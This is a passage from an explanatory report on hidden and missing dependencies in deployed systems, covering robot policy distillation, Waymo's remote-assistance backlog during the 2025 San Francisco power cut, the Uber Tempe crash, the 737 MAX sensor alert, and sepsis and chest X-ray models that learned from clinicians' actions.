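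Engineers can allow for errors by replacing $v$ with $\hat v + \varepsilon_v$ and $d$ with $\hat d - \varepsilon_d$, where the hats mark estimates and each $\varepsilon$ is the largest error they expect. With an allowance of 0.4 for speed, the filter would stop this robot in time. On a good surface, where the speed estimate is correct, it would keep the robot 98 centimetres away from obstacles when 50 would be enough. The guarantee also requires that the error never exceed the allowance, which is hard to establish for a foot that might slip by any amount.

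Errors in the body's estimated velocity also affect controllers that manage contact. *Safe Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation via Combined Model and Learning-based Control* (2026) uses an *admittance controller* on a legged robot to make its arm give way when something pushes against it. The controller needs the speed of the arm's tip, which depends on the speed of the body. The researchers trained a network on data from the real robot to correct the velocity estimate, and they included the corrections when training the policy in simulation.

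### What a robot can infer from its own steps

A walking robot can infer a lot about the ground and its own load from how its body has just moved. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* describes a common method in which a teacher policy receives hidden properties of the environment, while the student policy has only its last few moments of sensor readings.

Three projects made this approach standard for legged robots. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee and colleagues, 2020) gave the teacher the shape of the ground, its friction and the contact at each foot. The student had no cameras and learned to walk from a history of joint and IMU readings. *Rapid Motor Adaptation* (Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compressed properties such as friction and payload into a short list of numbers, and trained a second network to estimate that list from the robot's recent states and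 actions. *Learning Robust Perceptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots in the Wild* (Miki and colleagues, 2022) added measurements of terrain height and a memory that helps the robot detect when those measurements are wrong.

A robot can detect a heavy load from its recent movement, because its joints fall short of their commanded positions, but it can't detect a hole or a patch of ice this way before reaching it. A teacher policy that receives the friction everywhere as input might shorten its stride one step before the ice. The student takes that step with a gait suited to the ground it has already crossed, unless it was trained to walk carefully everywhere. A camera helps the robot detect the hole, but ice can look much like wet pavement.

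Even when a robot can infer a missing quantity, the estimate often depends on an assumption about the ground. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) calculated the height of the robot's body from its leg positions by assuming flat terrain. Ji and colleagues needed the height of each foot, because a foot that swings too low can land early or trip the robot, and rewarding the policy for lifting its feet hadn't been enough. Their estimator can use joint errors to identify which feet are touching the ground, then use those feet and the body's orientation to estimate the slope, and finally use the slope to calculate the height of the raised foot. This assumes that the ground is even, so a kerb between two footholds would make the answer wrong by the height of the kerb.

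Researchers disagree about how to represent what the robot infers. Ji and colleagues object that compressed lists of numbers have no readable meaning, so other parts of the robot's software can't use them. An engineer can also compare a named quantity, such as foot height, with a measurement.

### Object positions and joints that stick

A robot arm usually loses the exact pose (position and orientation) of the object it must handle. Isaac Lab's *Training a Gear Insertion Policy and ROS Deployment* describes a policy that puts a gear onto a shaft. In simulation the shaft's pose is exact, but on the real arm a depth camera and a pose-estimation program estimate it. Their estimates are typically off by 3 to 8 millimetres and 3 to 7 degrees. The developers therefore add random errors to the pose during training, up to 5 millimetres along each axis and up to 0.01 in each of the four numbers that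 encode orientation.

The tutorial's figure of about 5 degrees for the orientation error seems too high. An error of length $\varepsilon$ in these four numbers rotates the object by about $2\varepsilon$ radians, so the longest possible error, 0.02, gives 2.3 degrees. This is less than the smallest typical camera error. Isaac Lab reports that the policy worked on a real arm, so it may tolerate larger errors than those in its training. Random errors are also easier to handle than a badly calibrated camera, because they tend to cancel out over many readings, while a calibration error of 5 millimetres is the same in every reading.

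The same project found that its policy also depended on the simulator's joint physics, which was not one of its inputs. Simulated joints without friction always reach the positions that the policy commands, and a policy learns to rely on this. On the real arm, friction stopped the joints about 0.25 degrees short. The developers added joint friction to the simulation, and the policy learned to command larger movements as a result.

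### Teachers that learn what the student can copy

A simulator can give a flying robot its distances to obstacles, but a real robot with one forward camera loses most of them. The student could recover some by turning the camera, but a teacher that already has the distances gains nothing by turning. Two recent methods change the teacher during its training so that its actions are sensible given only the student's information.

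Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, reduce the teacher's reward whenever its choice differs from what the student would do. The teacher maximises the average of

$$r(s,a) - D_{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward and $D_{KL}$ measures the difference between the two policies' action probabilities. Training repeats these steps:

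1. The teacher practises the task, with the penalty in its reward.
2. The training program updates the teacher to earn more reward, and also adjusts its network directly towards the student's actions.
3. The student learns from the teacher on a sample of situations for which the simulator has rendered images.

Rendering images for every moment would be slow, so a third network learns to predict the student's action from the teacher's observations. The three networks share their final layers, which turn an internal description of the scene into an action.

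Mammadov and colleagues' method, RAIL, keeps the reward unchanged and restricts what the teacher's policy receives. Two encoders turn the teacher's and the student's observations into lists of numbers. Training makes the two lists similar when they describe the same moment and different when they describe different moments, which favours information that both observations contain. One policy then learns to act on the teacher's list, and at deployment it receives the student's list. It is crucial that the encoders are never trained on reward, because they would then learn to pass along whatever helps the teacher get more reward, including facts that the student can't recover.

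At the blind corner, the first method would penalise a teacher for braking only when the hidden car is there, because the student can't copy that behaviour. Slowing every time would remove the penalty. Under RAIL, the teacher's list shouldn't include the hidden car, so the teacher would sometimes crash while practising and learn to slow for the wall.

Messikommer and colleagues tried their method on three simulated tasks. The first was a maze in which the teacher could tell the safe path from lava but the student couldn't. The penalised teacher learned to walk around the maze, and its student reached the goal in every test. In the second task, a drone had to keep to a commanded velocity among four pillars. In the third, a robot arm had to open a drawer without blocking its own camera.

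Mammadov and colleagues used four simulated tasks. In Corners, the agent must reach one of four corners, and only the teacher is told which. In TunnelVision, the teacher detects obstacles on all sides, but the student detects only those in front. CollectHealth is a three-dimensional navigation task. In QuarterCheetah, the agent controls a running robot, and the student receives partly masked images. The table gives the student's success rate in per cent on the tasks scored as success or failure.

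| Training method | Drone | Drawer | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recordings | 5 | 16 | 24 | 12 | 28 |
| DAgger | 8 | 34 | 38 | 15 | 84 |
| COSIL (reinforcement learning with a bonus for agreeing with the teacher) | 30 | 56 | 28 | 0 | 8 |
| Student-Informed Teacher Training | 46 | 88 | 37 | 74 | 49 |
| RAIL | not tested | not tested | 100 | 100 | 98 |
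| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | not tested | not tested | 100 | 100 | 78 |

The drone's teachers all succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time, so a student success rate of 5 or 8 per cent is a very large drop. With the penalty, the teacher learned to point the camera in the direction of flight, though no reward term referred to the camera. But the penalty may not explain much of the improvement. The drone reached 38 per cent with the shared layers and no influence from student to teacher, and three training runs per version are too few to distinguish 38 from 46. The drawer results are better evidence, since the same change raised success from 61 to 88 per cent over five runs. Success on the drawer ranged from 77 to 95 per cent depending on the penalty's weight.

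RAIL did much better than the penalty method, even though Mammadov and colleagues searched for the best penalty weight on each task. On QuarterCheetah, its student scored 2,510, compared with 721 for the penalty method and 1,824 for reinforcement learning without a teacher. Reinforcement learning alone solved Corners and TunnelVision perfectly, so those tasks are weaker evidence for RAIL and mainly show how much harm an unsuitable teacher can do.

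A further test supports the idea that RAIL works by hiding information. The researchers trained a small network to predict the target corner from the teacher's encoded observation. It was right 25.4 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, although it recovered the agent's own position perfectly. When the researchers let rewards adjust the encoders, the teacher still succeeded every time in Corners, but the student's success fell from 100 to 28 per cent. The method does not formally guarantee that all private information is removed, and a small leak that affected only rare situations might barely change these averages.

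### Failures in simulation and on hardware

The evidence that missing signals cause failures comes mostly from simulation. In all seven tasks that the two teams used, students that copied an unrestricted teacher did worse than the teacher. Mammadov and colleagues also repeated their four tasks with the missing information given to the students, and every method then matched or approached the teacher. This is strong evidence that the missing information caused the gap, but none of the seven tasks used a physical robot.

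There is much less evidence from hardware. *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (2024) includes a video, possibly of a physical robot, in which a locomotion controller fails because of an error in its estimated state. The researchers gave their own policy the raw IMU readings instead of a separate estimator's output. That makes seven simulated tasks and at most one physical failure that researchers traced to a missing or wrong signal. The arm's joints stuck on real hardware, and Ji and colleagues saw shaky movements on their robot when they trained without varying the simulated robot's properties, but both problems came from inaccurate physics in the simulator.

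Engineers probably prevent many such failures before the first trial, because a policy can't run until every input is filled. The failures that do happen are hard to trace. To show that a wrong velocity estimate caused a fall, researchers need the true velocity, which the robot can't supply. In *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs* (2025), the researchers had to work out a real humanoid's forward speed from video. The robot fell during a fast turn under two of the three policies they compared, and they attribute the falls only to a loss of balance.

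## What happened when deployed vehicles lost help they had relied on?

Vehicles on public roads can depend on people as well as signals. A remote worker may answer a driverless car's questions, or a company may count on an employee in the driver's seat to brake when the software doesn't. Engineers plan for this help, so it usually isn't a hidden dependency, meaning one that no document records. But they can still badly misjudge how often the help will come in time.

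### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the area went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. The cars could do this without help, but they sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that they could go, and waited for the answer.

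Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of two state agencies that regulate robotaxis. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions for them. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm.

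Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the state's definition of needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as congestion.

Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its first detailed account, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Even if every long stop happened at a dark signal, about three in four crossings involved no long stop. A test of one car at one dark junction, with a remote worker ready to reply, would probably have gone well.

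### How the queue grew

Waymo hasn't published enough figures to reconstruct its queue, but an invented example shows how one like it can fail. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote workers, and each answer takes half a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request an hour, independently of the others. On average, about 6.7 workers are busy (800 × 0.5 / 60). With independent requests, this number typically varies by about its square root, here 2.6, so cars almost never have to wait for a free worker.

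The 20 workers can give 40 answers a minute, which is enough until each car asks three times an hour. Now suppose a power cut makes every car ask again after each six minutes of driving. The workers can't keep up, and the average wait becomes

$$W = \frac{Ns}{c} - d$$

where $N$ is the number of cars, $s$ the time per answer, $c$ the number of workers and $d$ the driving time between questions. With these numbers, $W$ is 800 × 0.5 / 20 − 6, or 14 minutes. Each car waits 14 minutes for every six it drives, and about 560 of the 800 are standing still at any moment. Keeping the waits short would take more than 60 workers.

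Doubling the ordinary number of requests would hardly have lengthened the wait, so small power cuts would give little warning of the delays a large one could cause. That fits Waymo's statements that its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages and that the first hours of this one went smoothly. The staffing was adequate only while cars requested help independently, and the power cut caused hundreds of them to request it for the same reason.

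Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* put Waymo's fleet across all cities at more than 2,500 cars. If all 70 assistants worked at once, each would cover roughly 36 cars. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give the actual ratio.

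In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so one car waiting for a response could hold up several that didn't need help. Smith also suspected that Waymo had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which could make delays grow faster than the shortage of staff alone would.

### A second queue for the emergency services

The company hotline that police and fire crews can call when they need to move a Waymo car also failed. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one staff member was on the line for 53 minutes.

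A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and firefighters had to move a third at the burning substation. The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, because the suspension didn't clear the cars already in the road. The agency says its records probably miss many incidents, but also that it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

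SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that Waymo apologised at the March hearing and attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests for remote help. The shortage of remote help therefore left cars standing in the road and also delayed the people trying to have them moved.

### Did the cars lose their mobile connection?

Before Waymo gave its explanation, several experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with the remote workers altogether. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. Smith raised the same possibility, but only as speculation.

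In its filing, Waymo blames the number of requests and doesn't mention mobile coverage. Nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on, which suggests that most weren't cut off for good. The late start of the trouble is less helpful as evidence, because it could reflect either a growing queue or phone masts failing some hours after a power cut switched them to batteries. A record of each car's connection during its stops would settle the question, but the filing doesn't include one.

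### What Waymo changed, and what its critics want

Waymo now has an internal alert for a sudden rise in questions about dark traffic signals, and it can mark a whole region as without power. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a Waymo director, as telling the hearing that cars with this information don't need to contact remote staff when they reach a dark signal.

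This is a better fix than hiring more staff because it removes most of the requests. But the cars now depend on a message about the power cut. If an earthquake took down the mobile network before the message arrived, they might stop and request help as they did in December.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the failure seemed to lie in how Waymo managed its operation, not in the cars' software. He wants regulators to require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said the problem was obvious in advance because California often loses power. She wants backup remote operations for large emergencies. On the standard scale of driving automation, a level 4 system must reach a safe state without a person's help. Smith argues that a car that can't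 do this, and instead pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help, may belong at level 3.

Waymo told the Commission that the event raised no safety issue for the current rule-making. San Francisco disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans that companies would test with the city. Both state regulators said in December 2025 that they were looking into the incident, but neither appears to have published a finding on its cause. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reported that the city's mayor asked the state for new standards in July 2026, after Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations.

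Waymo knew about this dependency but underestimated it. The company had added the confirmation check early in its deployment and kept it as the fleet grew. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had already called for emergency plans that accounted for remote assistants being overwhelmed. Another warning came in June 2025, when dispatchers handling an earlier emergency in the city called Waymo's hotline five times but got no effective response until the mayor texted the company.

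A test before release could have revealed the problem only if it covered the whole fleet. Waymo could have simulated several hundred cars in a city with a third of its traffic signals out, with no more remote workers than it actually employed. Even the short calculation above would have shown that the wait for help could rise suddenly.

### Recalls with other causes

The official filings for two of Waymo's 2026 recalls describe faults other than missing information, although both recalls look like further cases of it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the 2 July update of a filing Waymo first submitted to the US road safety regulator in June, covers 3,871 vehicles that could drive at speed into closed construction zones on freeways. Some had passed ramp closure signs in Phoenix, and others had driven between cones near San Francisco. The filing attributes this to software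 that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both, rather than to a missing map or closure notice.

Waymo's remedy included better identification of planned closures. But in November, three of its cars entered another active construction zone, and California barred the company from the state's freeways, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

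The other recall, in May, concerned flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. This resembles the behaviour of the driving models that detected an obstacle and drove into it anyway.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crossing. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with one employee in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in 2019.

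The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, so it was then roughly 110 metres away, and braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in less than 30 metres. But the software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time the label changed, it stopped using the earlier record of her movement, which it needed to predict her path.

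The Board found that the design did not account for jaywalking, so even a correct label might not have been enough. The software assigned a possible goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian near a crossing, but not to one elsewhere. It could still predict that person's path from recent movement, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was already too close to stop in time. It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake unnecessarily, and expected it to give the software time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the software would only sound an alarm and begin to slow the car gradually. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled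 Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving.

In an emergency, the design relied on the driver to notice the hazard and brake without a useful warning. The driver had been looking at a phone during the trip and looked up about a second before the crash. The Board concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. It named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one, and its managers seldom checked the recordings of what drivers were doing.

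Uber deliberately relied on the driver but underestimated how easily people's attention drifts when a machine rarely needs their help. The software's treatment of pedestrians was a separate fault, since the sensors had supplied the necessary information. After the crash, Uber ran a revised version of the software on the recorded data, and the Board reports that this version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

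Tests could have revealed both problems before the car went onto public roads. Uber could have tested the software by moving a dummy with a bicycle across a closed track, away from any marked crossing, as long as nobody in the car braked. In ordinary road testing, a driver who brakes in time prevents the crash but can also make the software look safer than it is. Uber could have tested the drivers by using its recordings to measure how long they looked away from the road.

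### A warning that needed an optional display

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had a dependency that went unnoticed at first. The aircraft has two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and Boeing intended every MAX to warn the pilots when the two disagreed. But the display software tied this warning to a gauge that airlines could buy as an option, so the warning never appeared on aircraft without the gauge.

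Boeing said in 2019 that its engineers had found the error in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. They judged that it didn't affect safety and left the fix for a later software update. In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia with a miscalibrated sensor, killing all 189 people on board. In its final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed the missing warning among the contributing factors, because the warning could have helped maintenance staff identify the faulty sensor after an earlier flight. Another factor was the aircraft's flight-control software, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor.

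Boeing knew about the dependency from 2017 onwards but underestimated it. It could have found the dependency before the first delivery with a simple test that fed disagreeing sensor readings to two sets of cockpit displays, one with the optional gauge and one without. Testing only the displays with the gauge would have missed the problem, because the warning would have worked every time.

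## Why did some medical warning systems work only after doctors had acted?

Software that warns of an illness is most useful before anyone suspects the illness. But the software learns from hospital records full of tests and treatments that doctors ordered because they already suspected something. A model can learn to react to these orders, and it will then appear to predict the disease when tested on past records. The model still receives such orders when it is in use, but doctors haven't placed them yet when a warning would help most.

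### How a record reveals a doctor's suspicion

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. A doctor who suspects it may order blood cultures, a blood lactate test, and antibiotics. These orders reveal the doctor's suspicion before any result comes back, so a warning model can learn to predict sepsis from them. A driving model can similarly learn to brake because the human driver has already begun to slow.

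Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish this reliance on doctors' actions from ordinary leakage, which checking timestamps can find. A lactate test ordered at 2 pm passes that check for a prediction at 3 pm, but that prediction is no evidence that the model could have given a warning at 1 pm, before the doctor ordered the test.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, used 42.9 million admissions to US hospitals to test how well a model could predict outcomes from basic facts about the patient and the admission, plus a list of everything the hospital charged for on the first day. The list included each test but not its result. They measured the model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is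 chance and 1 is perfect. For death in hospital, the model reached 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that also had test results, vital signs and doctors' notes. Much of the 0.89 came from the facts about the patient and the admission. The comparison is rough because the published model had learned from different patients.

One study of white blood cell counts found that patients with a normal count from a test at an unusual hour were, on average, less likely to survive three years than patients with an abnormal count. The hour was informative because someone had been worried enough about the patient to order a test in the middle of the night.

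### A model that ignores the illness

Such orders can inflate a model's measured performance. Suppose a model gives every patient a score of 1, raises it to 10 when a doctor orders antibiotics, and ignores temperature, blood pressure and every test result. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the patients who develop sepsis get antibiotics before they meet the formal criteria for it, and the rest get them later. Of the other patients, 10 per cent get antibiotics for some other reason.

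Researchers often take each patient's highest score up to some cut-off time and calculate the AUROC from those. If a share $p$ of the sepsis patients and a share $q$ of the others have had the order by then, and ties count as half, the result is

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p-q}{2}$$

| Predictions included | Sepsis patients with an order | Other patients with an order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
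| Before any antibiotic order | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Until the patient meets the sepsis criteria | 80% | 10% | 0.85 |
| The whole stay | 100% | 10% | 0.95 |

The model raises its score only after a patient's doctor has acted, so an AUROC of 0.85 "before sepsis" does not show that it gives early warning.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model adds up weighted information from the patient's record, including antibiotics, to produce a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. A score above the hospital's chosen threshold sets off an alert.

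Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model produced alerts for 18 per cent of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

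Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic trained the model on data that marked the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. But under that definition, the model was learning to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and it had no examples of cases they missed.

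Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then tested whether the model gave any warning before doctors acted. They examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They counted the earliest order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the first sign that a doctor had recognised the illness. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, this order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

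| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Cutting off the predictions at the blood culture order alone reduced the AUROC to 0.53, while cutting them off at the fluid order left it at 0.61. Doctors often order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so one would expect this pattern if the model depended on their suspicion.

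Epic's model may also have done worse because it had less information to use. Patients had a median of only 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, personal details and past visits, without any doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, suggests that much of the decline came from the difficulty of predicting earlier, and the rest from Epic's use of orders.

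The AUROC of 0.47 may also be below chance because Kamran and colleagues took the highest score in each period. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, while patients without sepsis typically stayed for more than three days. A patient without sepsis who never needed any of the listed treatments therefore had far more time to produce one high score. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that an earlier cut-off changes which patients and predictions are in the test, so the fall in AUROC can't measure how much the model depended on doctors' judgement. Kamran and colleagues' study is strong evidence that the model gave little early warning at this hospital, but weaker evidence about why.

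Epic responded that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and published evidence that it benefited patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. This doesn't contradict the Michigan result, because an alert that comes after the first test order might still speed up antibiotics. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not improve the time to antibiotics.

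### What changed in version 2

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. Its developers trained it to predict Sepsis-3, a standard definition that requires signs of both infection and organ damage. By August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

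*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems while it was in live use. The study first scored the model up to the time when patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, and then up to the earliest antibiotic, lactate or culture order, if that came sooner.

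| Health system | AUROC before the Sepsis-3 criteria | AUROC before the first order |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The small drops in score are good evidence that version 2 depends much less on these orders than version 1 did. Version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 in the same health systems on predictions made up to the time patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria. At Michigan, version 2's correct alerts typically came about seven hours before the first order.

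Doctors' decisions also affect which patients count as having sepsis. A patient meets this study's definition of Sepsis-3 only if somebody ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so a case that every doctor missed doesn't count. Staff could also see the alerts. If an alert led a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient with failing organs, that order could cause the patient to be counted as a sepsis case and the alert as a correct prediction. The researchers point out that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch to version 2, which is some reassurance. They also had to exclude many early cases because version 2 is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, which removed 30 per cent of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

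The time of a doctor's first order also only approximates when the doctor first suspected sepsis. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that warns two hours before "onset" could therefore warn five hours after a good doctor would have started antibiotics.

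In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the standard version 2, without local adjustment, at three hospitals near Boston. It ran silently, so its scores couldn't influence anyone's orders. Over 31,951 stays, the AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they checked hour by hour whether a recent high score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. In the hourly check, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

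This weakness is different from dependence on doctors' orders, since Tuttle and colleagues didn't cut off the predictions at the first order, but it shows how much the scoring method matters. Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. Their hospitals had adjusted the model locally. They also appear to have pooled predictions from all stages of a stay, whereas Tuttle and colleagues compared patients only at the same hour after admission. Most sepsis in the Boston hospitals began within 12 hours of arrival, so pooling could raise a model's AUROC just because it gave higher scores early in a stay.

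### The chest drain in the X-ray

A treatment can also be visible in an image. A *pneumothorax* is a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest, and the usual treatment is a drain, a tube that lets the air out. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, but a patient with a drain in place is usually in little danger, so a warning tool is most valuable for images without a drain.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a research model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no chest drain. The team then labelled the drains in the test images and found that 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases had one.

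| Pneumothorax cases | AUROC | Positive predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |

The overall score of 0.87 matched published results for this kind of model, so it didn't look suspicious, but it mostly reflected patients who had already been treated. This is an encoded dependency, like the warping in comma.ai's simulated images, because information about the doctor's decision reached the model through the picture.

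The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't prove that the model relied on the drain. The labels may have been more accurate for images with drains, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note, and a lung collapse large enough to need a drain may be easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence that models rely on drains. Models for detecting pneumothorax had performed differently on men and women, and drains were not equally common in the two groups. When the researchers balanced the drains between the sexes, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant.

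The labels in the public data still cause problems. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tests models that work with both images and text, repeated its main experiment on a second collection in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax, partly because ChestX-ray14 labels some images taken after treatment as positive.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients with pneumonia

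*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. But a model made of readable rules had learned from the same kind of data that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

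Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was effective. A triage tool built on this pattern would have classed them as low risk and recommended treating them at home, without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die when they receive intensive care and 20 per cent die at home. Almost all the asthmatic patients in the records received intensive care, so the model learns a risk of about 5 per cent. It has estimated $P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma})$ under the hospital's usual care, but the decision to send a patient home depends on the risk of death if they are sent home, $P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, do(\text{home}))$. Testing the model on held-out records wouldn't reveal the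 mistake, because the asthmatic patients in those records also went to intensive care.

The asthma case differs from the sepsis case in what is missing when the tool has to decide. The patient's asthma is already on record, but the intensive care has not happened yet, and the tool's advice could keep the patient from getting it.

The project never used the neural networks on patients. Its researchers could have corrected the networks' asthma problem, but they could not tell what other similar patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression, a simpler method in which they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

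Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of the patients with a more accurate kind of readable model. It adds up a separate contribution from each input, and from a few pairs of inputs:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

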